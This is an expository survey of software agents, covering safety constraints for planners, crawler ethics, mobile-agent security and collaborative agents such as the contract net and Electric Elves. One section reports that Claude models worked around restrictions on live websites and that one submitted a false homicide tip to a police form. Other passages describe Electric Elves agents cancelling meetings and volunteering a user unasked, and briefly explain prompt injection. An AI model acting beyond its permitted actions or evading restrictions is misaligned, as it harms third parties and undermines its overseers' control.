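*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) turned safety and tidiness into constraints that a planner can enforce. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, even if ordered to.

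The safety constraint is called *dont-disturb*. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its task and Wⱼ the state after its jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of the condition C that is true in W₀ is also true in every later state Wⱼ. To protect files that have no backup, a user could write

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

which means that each file f must either be on tape or still exist.

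The agent has to avoid new violations but need not repair old ones. If a user wants her files kept private and everyone can already read one of them, the agent may leave it that way. These constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that did nothing would satisfy all of them.

Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If an effect could violate one, the planner has four possible responses:

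- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing that matters.
- Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that the condition is false. If moving a file would overwrite another of the same name, for instance, it first makes sure that the name is free.
- Evade: the planner adds a step that keeps the constraint true in another way.
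- Refuse: the planner rejects the action and looks for a different one.

Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex to free space. It can't disavow the effect, because the file exists, or confront it, because deletion is unconditional. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or refuse to delete it. If every way of freeing enough space would break the constraint, the agent has to turn down the user's request.

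The comparison is quick, since the work grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. It is harder to predict how ruling out actions will change the search as a whole. The planner may have fewer plans to consider, or it may search for much longer and might never finish.

The constraint for tidiness, *restore*, is weaker. It lets a condition be false while the agent works, but the condition must be true again at the end unless the user's goal requires otherwise. With restore(compressed(f)), the Softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them, but it has to compress them again afterward. The user's request therefore takes priority over tidiness but not over safety.

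The planner first finds a safe way to achieve the goal and then adds steps to clean up. If it can't undo a change, it leaves it in place and moves on to the next. This can leave an avoidable mess, because the planner may have chosen a method with lasting effects when another method had none. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they examined, and thought this was because most actions on a computer are easy to reverse.

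They could have given the agent a utility function, as Horvitz later did for LookOut. They preferred constraints because an agent that looks for the best plan may have to examine every plan, while theirs could stop at the first acceptable one. But their agent can't weigh a small harm against a large benefit, so it would protect a worthless file as firmly as a thesis.

The theory also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has predictable effects. None of these assumptions holds in the setting the Softbot was built for. If its records list paper.tex as being on tape but the tape is blank, it will delete the only copy without breaking any constraint it can detect. Weld and Etzioni listed how to weaken these assumptions as the most important open question, and in 1994 they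 had not implemented even the basic scheme.

Someone also has to write the constraints. A rule about backups would not stop the Softbot from mailing a confidential memo to the wrong Mitchell, because doing so doesn't destroy any files.

Thrift and vigilance proved harder to formalise. An agent might have to compare every plan to guarantee that it uses as little of a resource as possible. A vigilant agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy away something a colleague was still using. It might also spend all its time looking for accidents to prevent, and Weld and Etzioni expected users to find vigilance "extremely annoying".

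### The people who run the sites

An information agent also uses computers whose owners have delegated nothing to it and may get nothing in return. David Eichmann, who ran a crawler called the RBSE Spider at the University of Houston–Clear Lake, argued in *Ethical Web Agents* that people could no longer search the web without such programs. He also admitted that many of them overloaded servers by requesting pages too quickly or requesting the same ones repeatedly. Some could get stuck on sites that generated new pages for as long as the crawler kept following links.

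Eichmann proposed duties for service agents, which build a service for many people, and for user agents, which work for one person. Both should identify whoever is responsible for them and match their pace to what the server can handle. A service agent should also share its results, stay within the limits that site owners set, and keep its information accurate and current. A user agent should send each question to a suitable place, which usually means searching an existing index instead of crawling the web itself. It should also prevent its user's requests from having unexpected consequences.

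Some of these duties conflict. A crawler can keep its index current only by visiting sites often, so giving users fresher answers puts more load on the sites. Respecting site owners' limits can also leave gaps in the index. In February 1994 the RBSE Spider mapped about 36,000 documents, 59% of which had only one link leading to them. A crawler that stayed away from one page might therefore never discover others that their owners were happy to share.

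Site owners can state their limits through the robots exclusion convention, which Martijn Koster introduced after crawlers had overloaded his server. The owner puts a file at a standard address on the site, listing which crawlers may visit which parts. One owner might exclude all crawlers except three, and let two of those into a single directory. The file doesn't block crawlers, so the convention works only if designers program them to look for the file and follow it.

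Owners can also block an agent outright. When Doorenbos and colleagues tested BargainFinder, an earlier shopping agent, three of the eight online music stores it tried to visit blocked it. A shopper who relied on its list would have missed those stores' prices. Eichmann thought that agents were too useful for people to give up, even if the agents had to imitate human visitors to avoid detection. An agent that did so would evade the owner's block by violating its duty to identify itself.

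Nwana repeated many of these duties in 1996 but thought that such issues would become critical only in the medium to long term.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to the report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

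Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. The model filled out a form indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder. In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

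Weld and Etzioni's method would have been little help here, because it needs a description of everything an action will change, and nobody writes such descriptions for randomly selected pages. ShopBot had a small version of the same problem in 1997, since it could learn what a form did only by submitting it. It discarded forms with fields for such things as a name, address and phone number, and submitted made-up product names to the rest. That rule was reasonable for shops, where a mistaken query would usually do no harm, but it could also have let through a tip form that accepted anonymous messages.

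The police learned what had happened only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). By then 81 days had passed. Anthropic had not noticed for more than two months, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that the cases involve real victims and grieving families.

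The tip was marked as spam and probably did little harm, but that was luck rather than a result of Anthropic's oversight. Although an agent can compress a file again, it can't take back a message that someone may have read. The sender can only warn the recipient, and a later warning is less useful. If the form had named the company responsible, as Eichmann's first duty requires, the police could have contacted Anthropic in July.

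Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A test can often use saved copies of web pages, but a traveller who wants today's fares needs an agent with live access. She could let the agent read pages but forbid it to submit forms. That rule would have prevented both the false tip and the submissions to the government website. It would also have made ShopBot useless, because ShopBot found prices by submitting search forms.

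## Mobile agents: delegating to a program that runs on other people's computers

ShopBot stayed on one computer and sent its queries to the stores, whereas a mobile agent would have moved to the stores' computers and run there. A mobile agent is a running program that moves itself and its data from one computer to another. Each computer that receives and runs it is called a host. The user has to rely on the agent and also on the owner of every host, who may be a stranger or a company that wants to sell her something.

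### What moves

Nwana thought mobility was neither necessary nor sufficient for being an agent. Letizia is an agent even though it does all its work from its user's machine, and some programs that move aren't agents. For example, an operating system may move a running program to a less busy machine. *Mobile Agent Systems*, a survey from the University of Southampton, points out that the system makes that decision, whereas a mobile agent decides for itself when to leave. Nwana counted mobile agents as agents because they were autonomous and cooperated with others. He had to insist on this because the computing press of 1996 used "agent" almost as a synonym for a mobile program.

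Moving code is much more common than moving a running program. A browser downloads the JavaScript in a web page and runs it, and an office program may send a database a query written in SQL. Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, call the first "code on demand" and the second "remote evaluation". In both cases the code moves before it starts running and then stays where it is.

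A mobile agent moves from one computer to another partway through its work. In a system with strong mobility, the host suspends the agent and sends its code, its data and a record of the point it has reached to the next machine. An agent that leaves after checking the twelfth flight on a list will continue there with the thirteenth. With weak mobility, the code starts from the beginning on arrival, so the programmer has to make the agent record that it has already checked twelve flights. In both cases the agent carries its data with it, including anything private that its user gave it.

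### A Telescript agent's journey

General Magic's Telescript was the first commercial system for mobile agents. Its network consists of "places", each offering a service. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, imagines a shopping centre with a place for theatre tickets, a place for flowers and a directory. A stationary agent in each place runs the service and deals with visiting agents.

White, who helped lead Telescript's development, describes how a man called Chris might book a flight to Boston. Chris gives his dates, choice of airline and credit card number to a program on his handheld device, which creates an agent. The agent runs the instruction "go" with a "ticket" that specifies its destination and may set a deadline for reaching it. Telescript's software on the device packages the agent and sends it to the airline's computer, which checks whom the agent represents and resumes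 running it at its next instruction.

The agent then uses the instruction "meet" to contact the airline's agent, which compares Chris's name with the one on the card, books the flight and supplies a confirmation number. Chris's agent creates a second agent to watch his return flight, then goes home, delivers the itinerary and ends. The second agent waits at the airline until the day of the flight, then checks for delays every hour and goes home if it finds one. White adds that the airline might charge Chris for the second agent's "room and board".

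Chris's device has to be online only when an agent leaves or returns, which saved money when people paid for each minute of a connection. An agent can also connect to its user's device from wherever it is, for example to let her choose seats from a seating plan, but only if the device is reachable at the time.

### Permits

Each Telescript agent has a permit that lists the instructions the agent may use, such as the one that creates other agents. The permit can also cap the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computing it does. The system blocks any instruction the permit doesn't allow and destroys any agent that exceeds a cap.

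The agent's owner, the place and the region (a group of machines with one operator) can each issue a permit, and the agent may do only what all three allow. A host can therefore narrow the authority the owner granted but can't widen it. An agent that creates others has to share its allowance with them, so it can't get around a cap by copying itself. According to *Info on Telescript*, an online summary of the system, a place could charge an agent for admission in units called "Teleclicks".

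This allowance does not limit how many dollars the agent can spend. Permits, as White describes them, would not stop Chris's agent from buying a first-class ticket, because the airline's agent checks only that the card is his. If Chris wants a price limit, he has to include it in the agent's instructions.

A limit set before departure can also end a task too early. One of White's sample programs creates an agent that waits at a warehouse until a product becomes cheap enough. The warehouse cuts all its prices by 5% on the first of each month. The agent uses at most 90% of its lifetime and computing allowance on the task, keeping the rest for the return trip, so it may leave before the price falls far enough.

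Suppose a customer sends this agent out on 10 January to wait for a $100 camera to fall to $90, and gives it a lifetime of 60 days. The price falls to $95 on 1 February and $90.25 on 1 March. On 5 March, after 54 days, the agent leaves. She might well have paid the extra 25 cents, but the program has no step for asking her. It reports only that the agent reached its limit, not the last price it found, so she can't tell how close the price came to $90.

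### When travelling saves traffic

The main argument for mobile agents was that they would reduce network traffic. Nwana borrows an example from the writer Peter Wayner, in which a woman wants to fly from Baltimore to Austin. She will leave between 7 and 9.30 in the morning and must arrive before noon, with at most one connection and no change at Chicago O'Hare. Her home computer could fetch every flight in that period from several airline databases, perhaps more than 200 flights, and search them itself. Alternatively, she could send an agent of less than 2 kilobytes to search each database on the computer that holds it.

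Nwana doesn't work out the traffic. Assume that there are five databases with 40 suitable departures each, that each flight record takes up 0.5 KB, and that a request for records takes 0.2 KB. Fetching everything then requires

5 × (0.2 + 40 × 0.5) = 101 KB.

A 2 KB agent makes six trips, one to each of the five databases and one home. If it keeps only the best flight it has found so far, it is 2 KB on the first trip and 2.5 KB on the other five, for a total of 14.5 KB, or about a seventh of the traffic.

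The saving shrinks if she wants to see every flight that meets her conditions, since the agent then has to carry its earlier finds to each new database. If a share s of the flights qualify, it picks up 20s KB at each stop, and the total is

6 × 2 + 20s × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 12 + 300s KB.

When s is about 0.30, this equals the 101 KB needed to fetch everything. At higher values of s, the agent creates more traffic than it saves.

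She could also send a separate 2 KB program to each database and have it return its results directly, which is called remote evaluation. Or the databases might accept her conditions as part of the request and send only the flights that meet them.

| Total traffic in KB | Best flight only | 10% of flights qualify | 30% of flights qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch every record | 101 | 101 | 101 |
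| One agent visits all five databases | 14.5 | 42 | 102 |
| A separate program goes to each database | 12.5 | 20 | 40 |
| The databases filter their own records | 3.5 | 11 | 31 |

Most of the saving therefore comes from searching where the data is, and an agent that travels from one database to the next adds to the traffic. Travelling between databases makes more sense if the result at one stop affects what the agent does at the next. For example, one of White's agents buys theatre tickets for any free evening and then orders roses for that date. Carzaniga and colleagues found it hard to think of searches that needed such a sequence, and harder to program one that didn't consult the user along the way.

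Whether the agent saves time also depends on the speed of the connection. On a modem that carried 14,400 bits a second, 101 KB would take 56 seconds. The agent that keeps only the best flight uses the woman's own line twice, for a total of 4.5 KB, which would take 2.5 seconds. On a line of 100 megabits a second (Mbps), the 101 KB would arrive in about 8 milliseconds, and the agent would probably be slower because each host has to check it, unpack it and start it.

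### The IBM assessment and a measured comparison

Three researchers at IBM, Harrison, Chess and Kershenbaum, weighed the case for mobile agents in a paper that the company put online in March 1995. *Mobile Agent Systems* credits them with identifying several advantages besides lower network traffic. For example, an agent can keep working if its user's machine fails, and it recovers more easily from a lost connection because it carries the whole state of the task. But the researchers concluded that, with one rather narrow exception, other methods could do anything that mobile agents could.

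Supporters could accept this conclusion. In Milojicic's *Mobile agent applications*, a set of interviews from 1999, David Kotz of Dartmouth College said he didn't expect mobile agents to make anything entirely new possible. He valued them because one technology could solve many problems in a uniform way. That is a reasonable argument for a programmer with many such problems, but not for a traveller who only wants to book a flight.

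Gray, Kotz and colleagues (2001) also measured the effect of network speed in *Mobile-Agent versus Client/Server Performance*. They had up to ten computers search for keywords in 60 documents on a single server. In the conventional design, each computer downloaded all 60 documents, about 246 KB, and searched them itself. In the other design, each computer sent an agent to search on the server and bring back the matching documents, which the experimenters fixed at 5% or 20% of the total.

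Gray and colleagues tested three agent systems. Two of them, D'Agents and EMAA, were clearly faster than the conventional design on networks of 1 and 10 Mbps. At 100 Mbps the conventional design was faster, because downloading took almost no time and its search program, written in a faster language, took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 56 or more for the agents. The third system, NOMADS, was far slower at every network speed, which Gray and colleagues attributed to software that had not yet been tuned for speed.

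The experiment favored the agents in two ways. The server in the conventional design couldn't search its own documents, although an ordinary search service can. Gray and colleagues had also switched off all three agent systems' security features, which would have taken extra time. Each agent visited only one server, so the results are not evidence for sending an agent to several servers.

### Protecting the host

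A company that accepts mobile agents lets strangers run programs on its computers. Nwana reported that the idea sent "shivers up many spines" at BT, where a firewall kept outsiders off the internal network.

Hosts try to establish whom an agent represents before they run it. Telescript required proof of this whenever an agent entered a new region. According to *Mobile Agent Systems*, an agent that a place had refused could go to a special place called "purgatory", where it had a short time to choose another destination. Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents*, lists four parties that a host might want to identify: the programmer who wrote the agent, whoever signed its code, the person who sent it, and the last host it visited. A host might trust the sender without knowing what the last host did to the agent.

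The host can also restrict what the agent's language allows. Telescript agents ran inside an interpreter, a program that carries out their instructions one by one, and had no instruction for writing directly to the host's memory or disk. Such restrictions limit the kinds of harm an agent can do but not always the amount. Gray and colleagues explain that standard Java could confine an agent to one directory but could not stop it from filling the disk with junk. NOMADS therefore capped how much and how fast an agent could write to disk, and how much it could use the processor and the network.

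With all these measures, a host is about as safe from a mobile agent as from any other untrusted program. Kotz thought in 1999 that most of the security problems were relatively well solved, except for protecting the agent from its host.

### Protecting the agent

A host must be able to read an agent's instructions to carry them out. Encryption can protect the agent between hosts, but the host must ordinarily decrypt it before running it. A dishonest airline could then find Chris's card number in the agent's data, or learn the highest fare he would pay and charge him that. It could also delete the agent, or run copies of it repeatedly to see how it responds to different offers.

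The host computer could also change the agent and send it on, which Vigna calls "brainwashing". Suppose a traveller's agent has found a fare of $280 at one airline. The next airline changes this to $380 in the agent's memory and offers its own seat for $300. The agent, working as its programmer intended, buys the $300 seat. Vigna points out that other people will attribute a brainwashed agent's actions to someone it officially represents, such as the traveller.

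Researchers proposed several defences, three of which show how much a sender can hope for.

**State appraisal**, which Farmer, Guttman and Swarup proposed in 1996, gives the agent a test that each new host runs on the agent's data before deciding what to let the agent do. The test might require that the fares for the separate legs of a journey add up to the recorded total. If the dishonest airline changed only the total from $280 to $380, the next host would detect the mismatch and could refuse to let the agent spend money. If the airline had also changed the fares for the legs to match, the data would pass. State appraisal detects only changes that break a rule included in the test. It also needs an honest host to run the test, and it can't restore the original fare.

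**Execution traces**, which Vigna had proposed earlier, require each host to keep a log of the steps the agent took and the information it received. The host signs a short summary of the log, so it can't later alter the log without detection. If the traveller becomes suspicious, she asks for the logs and runs the agent again on the recorded information. No legitimate step turns $280 into $380, so her result will differ from the one the dishonest airline signed. This tells her which host cheated, but only after the agent has bought the ticket, and only if she has a reason to look. A host that gave the agent false information from the start, such as an invented price, could still produce a log that matches.

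**Computing with encrypted functions** aims to prevent the host from reading what it runs. In some encryption schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. Write E(m) for the encryption of m, and suppose that a traveller scores flights by adding $40 for each hour of travel to the fare. Her agent carries E(1) and E(40). For a $280 flight that takes five hours, the host calculates

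E(1)²⁸⁰ × E(40)⁵ = E(280 + 200) = E(480).

The host can't read how much she values her time or the score, because only she can decrypt them. But the agent can't read the score either, so it can't choose a flight until it returns, which removes much of the benefit of sending it. The host can still supply a false fare, replace the result with another encrypted number, or delete the agent. Sander and Tschudin proposed this kind of computing for mobile agents in 1998, and in 2004 Vigna knew of no practical applications.

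None of the three prevents a host from destroying an agent. The designers of TACOMA, a system from Norway and the United States, planned for an agent to leave a "rear guard" at each stop, which would launch a replacement if the agent vanished. That would help with a search, but an agent sent to buy a ticket might only be late, and the traveller could end up with two tickets if the replacement bought one as well.

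### Watching from a distance

A user can stop Claude Code by interrupting it on her own computer. If her mobile agent is running on an airline's computer, she can send it a message, but the airline decides whether the message arrives. White justified permits partly on the grounds that agents would usually run unattended on servers, where a user was less likely to notice misbehaviour. Carzaniga and colleagues ask how anyone could even update an agent running "in the wild" at an unknown location.

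Some systems supported monitoring. EMAA let users follow and control their agents remotely, and *Mobile Agent Systems* describes a German project in which each host reported an agent's new location to the agent's home server. This would be useful on a company's own machines, where an agent is more likely to get lost than to reach a dishonest host. Elsewhere, the user has to rely on the host's reports, which may be false. A host may report that the agent has left when it is still there, or return one copy and keep another. A user who sent an agent so that she could switch off her computer also won't be monitoring it.

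So the user has to rely mainly on two of the three controls over delegated work, the limits she sets beforehand and the checks she makes afterwards. Often the best limit is to give the agent nothing a host could misuse. In Nwana's example, the agent brings a schedule home for the woman to accept or reject, so it doesn't need her card number. If it must buy something, she could give it a card with a low limit, which her bank would enforce even if a host had altered the agent.

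Afterwards, she needs evidence that doesn't come only from the agent, since a host may have changed the agent's records. She could compare its bookings with her bank statement and the airline's own confirmation. Neither would show whether the agent had missed a cheaper fare.

### Why the platforms did not spread

Telescript reached the public through Sony's Magic Link, a handheld device that connected to an AT&T messaging service. Dozens of other systems followed, most written in Java. Carzaniga and colleagues cite a census that listed 72 by 2000, about one new system a month since 1994. But in 1999 Milojicic wrote that the promised deployment "has not materialized". Dag Johansen of TACOMA, whom he interviewed, had spent six years building applications and found that most useful agents made only one trip.

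In *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (2002), Kotz, Gray and Rus concluded that the field should shift its emphasis to mobile code in all its forms. The main conference on mobile agents met for the last time that year.

In 2004, Vigna gave ten reasons why mobile agents had failed. Besides the problems with identity, brainwashing and secrets, he argued that they usually performed worse than simpler methods and were hard to design, write and debug. They needed special software on every host and a common vocabulary for interacting with what was there, and neither was widely available. They also spread much as worms do, so a network built to carry them could also carry attacks. Roth (2004) remarked in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents* that malware was still the only widespread form of mobile agent.

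Vigna based his list largely on his own experience, and some of the reasons he gives for the failure could be results of it. Hosts had little reason to install the software while there were few useful agents, and programmers had little reason to write agents while there were few hosts. Carzaniga and colleagues, including Vigna, found it hard to tell whether the lack of a secure, reliable system had caused the lack of applications or the reverse.

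They also explain why other technologies took over the obvious applications. Search engines such as Google made it pointless to send an agent around the web for information. Web pages with JavaScript gave users new functions without anyone having to accept a stranger's running program. Mobile agents did have advantages in managing networks, the field in which Appleby and Steward built their prototype at BT. An agent looking for the busiest connection needs to carry only one number from machine to machine, so it doesn't grow as it travels. But the companies that ran networks already had established tools.

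Shops also had a commercial reason not to host mobile agents. The music stores that blocked BargainFinder would have been very unlikely to install software to let a price-comparison agent run on their own computers.

Agents built on language models have not revived these platforms. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police over the web, without moving to their server. Moving such an agent would gain little. Its instructions and notes could travel, but the model that chooses its actions is far too large, so the agent would have to contact the model from every host it visited. This would bring back the network traffic that moving was supposed to save.

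Agents that don't move between computers still face some of the dangers that mobile agents did. A company that runs an agent for customers on its own machines can usually read what those customers tell it, as a Telescript host could. A website can also change an agent's behaviour without running it, by including text that the model mistakes for its user's instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. But the website doesn't control the computer the agent runs on, so it can't prevent the user from stopping the agent.

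## Collaborative agents: tasks passed from one agent to another

A collaborative agent can ask an agent on another computer to do work there, whereas a mobile agent would travel to that computer itself. A collaborative agent divides its task and negotiates with other agents, so part of what a user delegates may end up with programs she has never heard of.

Maes also described her interface agents as collaborating, but with the person whose mail or calendar they handled. Nwana points out that such collaboration may need no special language, and that interface agents contact other agents mostly to ask for advice. Collaborative agents have to agree on who does what, and may bargain until they reach terms that both accept, unlike groups of simple reactive agents, which never negotiate.

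Dividing a task is worthwhile only if the group does better than its best member would alone. Nwana, paraphrasing Huhns and Singh, writes this as

V(Σ agentᵢ) > max V(agentᵢ),

where V is value, which could mean speed, reliability, accuracy or a mixture. If one agent books the right hotel 80% of the time and another 60%, together they have to be right more than 80% of the time. A group can pass this test on speed and fail it on accuracy, so someone has to choose V first. The formula also omits the time a user spends explaining the task to the group and checking its work.

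### The contract net

The best-known procedure for passing on tasks is the contract net, which Smith published in 1980 and developed further with Davis. Kraus summarises it in *An overview of incentive contracting* (1996). The agent that has a task is called the manager, and the agent that takes it on is called the contractor.

1. Announcement: the manager tells other agents about the task.
2. Bid: agents that are free compare the announcements they have received and bid for the tasks that suit them.
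3. Award: the manager chooses a bid, and the two agents have an explicit agreement.
4. Report: the contractor does the work and returns the results, which the manager combines with the results of other tasks.

The manager is also responsible for monitoring the work. A contractor can announce part of its task and become a manager itself.

Kraus points out that the contract net assumes agents share a goal, describe their abilities honestly when they bid, and do their best if they win. That is reasonable if one organisation designed them all. Malone and colleagues used a version of the procedure to share computing jobs among workstations, giving each job to the machine with the earliest estimated finish time. In simulations, sharing helped whenever the machines were more than lightly loaded, even if the estimates were badly wrong. Pooling more than eight or ten machines often added little benefit.

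Honest bids are harder to get from companies that compete. In Sandholm's version for delivery firms, the price is halfway between the contractor's bid and the most the manager will pay. If the manager will pay up to $100, a firm whose costs are $60 gets $80 by bidding $60 but $95 by bidding $90, provided no other firm bids less. The manager can therefore no longer tell from a bid what the work costs.

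### Planning a visitor's day

Pleiades, the Carnegie Mellon system that arranged visits, kept its task agents and information agents in separate layers. To plan a visit, the system looked up the visitor's employer and interests in online sources and resolved any inconsistencies. It then searched personnel databases for suitable professors. The visitor-hosting agent queried the professors' calendar agents to find out whether and when the professors could meet the visitor, and emailed those who had no such agent. It collected the replies, drew up a schedule and booked rooms. A human organiser could approve the schedule, reject it or suggest changes.

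Pleiades had no central planner. Each agent made its own plans and sent the others its constraints and expectations, so the organiser had no overall plan to read before the work began. If the schedule paired the visitor with the wrong professor, the cause might be a mistake about her interests, an error in the personnel database, or a poor choice by the visitor-hosting agent. Information agents also stored their answers to common questions, which saved time but could leave a professor on the list after he had moved away.

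Each agent in Pleiades had to keep track of which other agents it might need. Genesereth's facilitators made this unnecessary, but an agent that registered with one could no longer refuse requests. In the contract net, an agent can decline a task by not bidding on it. Before letting his calendar agent join a system, a professor would want to know whether it could refuse requests, since an agent that couldn't might fill his afternoons with visitors.

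*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes PHOSPHORUS, a program that matched requests to people and agents with the right abilities. When no single person or agent could meet a request, PHOSPHORUS divided it. For example, when asked who could discuss all of a large research project, it returned different researchers for different parts. The requesting agent didn't need information about how the project was organised, but it also couldn't control how PHOSPHORUS divided the request.

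### A user, her agent and its subcontractor

Suppose a traveller tells agent A to get her to Boston for a job interview at two o'clock. A asks agent B, which books flights, for the cheapest flight that arrives by one o'clock. B buys a seat on a flight that lands at 12.55. B has done what A asked, but the traveller would gladly have paid $50 more to arrive at ten.

The traveler had given agent A an open task, but A passed agent B a narrower one and left out the reason for it, her interview. B therefore can't suggest an earlier flight to reduce the risk of her being late. A could tell B everything it knows, but if B works for an airline, the airline might charge her more because she has to be on time.

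Reports lose detail on the way back too. Agent B tells agent A that it has booked a flight, and A tells the traveller that the trip is arranged. Both reports are true, but she doesn't learn from either that she will have 65 minutes to get from the runway to the interview. A might also repeat a false report from B without checking it, so she still needs the airline's own confirmation.

When a traveller's agent, A, passes her flight booking to another agent, B, A becomes both her contractor and B's manager. Under the contract net, B is responsible for booking the flight, and A for monitoring B and dealing with the result. If the booking goes wrong and she is late for an interview, the company that supplies A may owe her a refund, but she authorised the booking and remains accountable for it, so she has to explain the delay to the interviewer. She therefore needs to settle beforehand whether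 A may use other agents, how much of her money they can spend, and whether stopping A also stops them.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how often a request gets lost between agents. In one experiment, simulated users in groups of 4, 8 or 16 each had their own agent, and the agents in a group shared a food order or a booking. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that completed it had been sent the request by another agent or given it by its own user. But the request was in the text that this agent's model could read in only 47–67% of those runs. The group honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the model could read it and 19–36% when it couldn't.

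These agents served different users, so the experiment isn't quite a chain of delegation, but it clearly shows that a message can be sent without being taken into account. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With the check, 73% of Claude Opus 5's failed cases and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when rerun unchanged. Letting only one lead agent place the order did no better than rerunning the cases unchanged.

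### Paying for effort that nobody can see

B may also understand the task but do it carelessly. Kraus considered contractors that have their own interests and can choose how much effort to make. The manager sees the result but not the effort, and the result depends partly on luck. Kraus adapted her methods from economists' work on relationships such as those between employers and employees.

In one of Kraus's examples, a cleaning robot hires another company's robot to collect recyclable garbage. The garbage collected will be worth 8 or 10, and high effort makes 10 more likely. The hired robot can gain 1 by refusing and doing other work. Kraus's solution is to pay it 1.25 if the garbage is worth 8 and 3.25 if it is worth 10. The table compares this with a fixed fee of 3.

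| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the effort to the contractor | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that the haul is worth 10 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| Average value of the haul | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| Contractor's average gain, fixed fee | 2 | 1 |
| Contractor's average gain, Kraus's contract | 0.75 | 1 |
| Manager's average gain, fixed fee | 5.5 | 6.75 |
| Manager's average gain, Kraus's contract | 6.75 | 6.75 |

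With the fixed fee, the contractor does better by making little effort, so the manager keeps 5.5. If the fixed fee were 2, the contractor would still take the job and make little effort, and the manager would keep 6.5. Under Kraus's contract, low effort pays less than refusing the job, so the contractor works hard. The manager then keeps 6.75, as much as it could keep if it watched the contractor at no cost.

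The contractor bears all the risk. One time in eight it works hard, finds little, and gets 1.25 for effort that cost it 2. A contractor that dislikes risk will want compensation. Kraus reports that even imperfect monitoring may then be worth its cost, but that monitoring brings no gain when the contractor is indifferent to risk.

The method works only if the manager can measure the result and both sides know the odds. A manager can weigh a haul of garbage, but someone who delegates a literature search can't easily put a value on the papers it missed. Payment must also affect what the contractor does. Kraus proposed that designers build agents to maximise a utility that rises with money, with the profits going to their owners. If an agent wasn't built this way, a contract like hers can influence only the company that runs the agent.

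A manager may also know too little about a new contractor to estimate the odds. In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011) combined payment by results with two other controls, monitoring and the contractor's concern for its reputation. In their model, monitoring shows how a contractor behaves, which helps the manager decide whether to use it again. The manager compares the value of that knowledge, which is low if the two are unlikely to deal with each other again, with the cost of monitoring.

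### Kasbah

Kasbah, which Chavez and Maes designed at MIT, was a website for classified advertisements. Each user had an agent that looked through the advertisements, bargained with other agents within price limits its user had set, and bought or sold on her behalf.

Nwana listed Kasbah with the interface agents, perhaps because it came from Maes's group. But he also wrote that interface agents don't negotiate at length with other agents, and negotiating was much of Kasbah's purpose. By his definitions, its agents fit better with the collaborative ones, although a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have opposing goals. Nwana allowed for this by treating competitive agents as a possible subclass of every type.

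Two agents with opposed interests can still both gain. If a seller will accept $40 for a camera and a buyer will pay up to $60, any price in between suits both. The agents are bargaining over how to split the $20 difference, and either would do better by hiding its user's limit. Nwana listed as an open question whether agents should be allowed to lie in such negotiations.

A price limit is easy to state, and a seller who sets one knows the lowest price she can get. It protects the buyer less, because his agent could stay under $60 and still buy him a broken camera.

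Chavez and Maes had published only preliminary ideas about Kasbah when Nwana wrote his survey. Nwana reported that MIT had tested or was testing its demonstration agents with users and that the results were mostly promising, but he gave no figures for Kasbah.

### The Electric Elves

In June 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using a team of collaborative agents called Electric Elves in its own office. The system ran day and night for seven months. Nine of its roughly 15 agents were personal agents called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Others tracked flights, scheduled meetings and matched people to tasks.

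Each Friday agent estimated its user's location from her calendar, a satellite positioning device, infrared signals in the building and activity on her computer. If she seemed likely to miss a meeting, it asked her whether to postpone it, cancel it or let it go ahead without her, and told the other people's agents what she decided. It could also order her lunch. According to Chalupsky and colleagues, the agents ordered so many sandwiches that a local Subway owner wondered about marketing to computers. A Friday agent could also volunteer its user to give a research presentation.

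Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, explain how the first version went wrong. Like the Calendar Apprentice at Carnegie Mellon, each Friday learned a decision tree from its user's past choices. It learned another tree for deciding when to leave a choice to her. If she didn't answer, it waited indefinitely while her colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then had it act on its own after five minutes, with these results:

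- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- One volunteered its user, Tambe, for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The time limit returned decisions to the agent in the same cases where it had learned to leave them to its user. Waiting for her to answer was no better, because every minute of silence also delayed a roomful of people. Horvitz's rule for when to act or ask weighs the burden on one user and does not account for the others.

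Scerri and colleagues therefore had each Friday plan a sequence of steps. It could ask its user, take the decision back if she didn't reply, or postpone the meeting to buy time. In simplified form, the expected value of asking for a while and then deciding is

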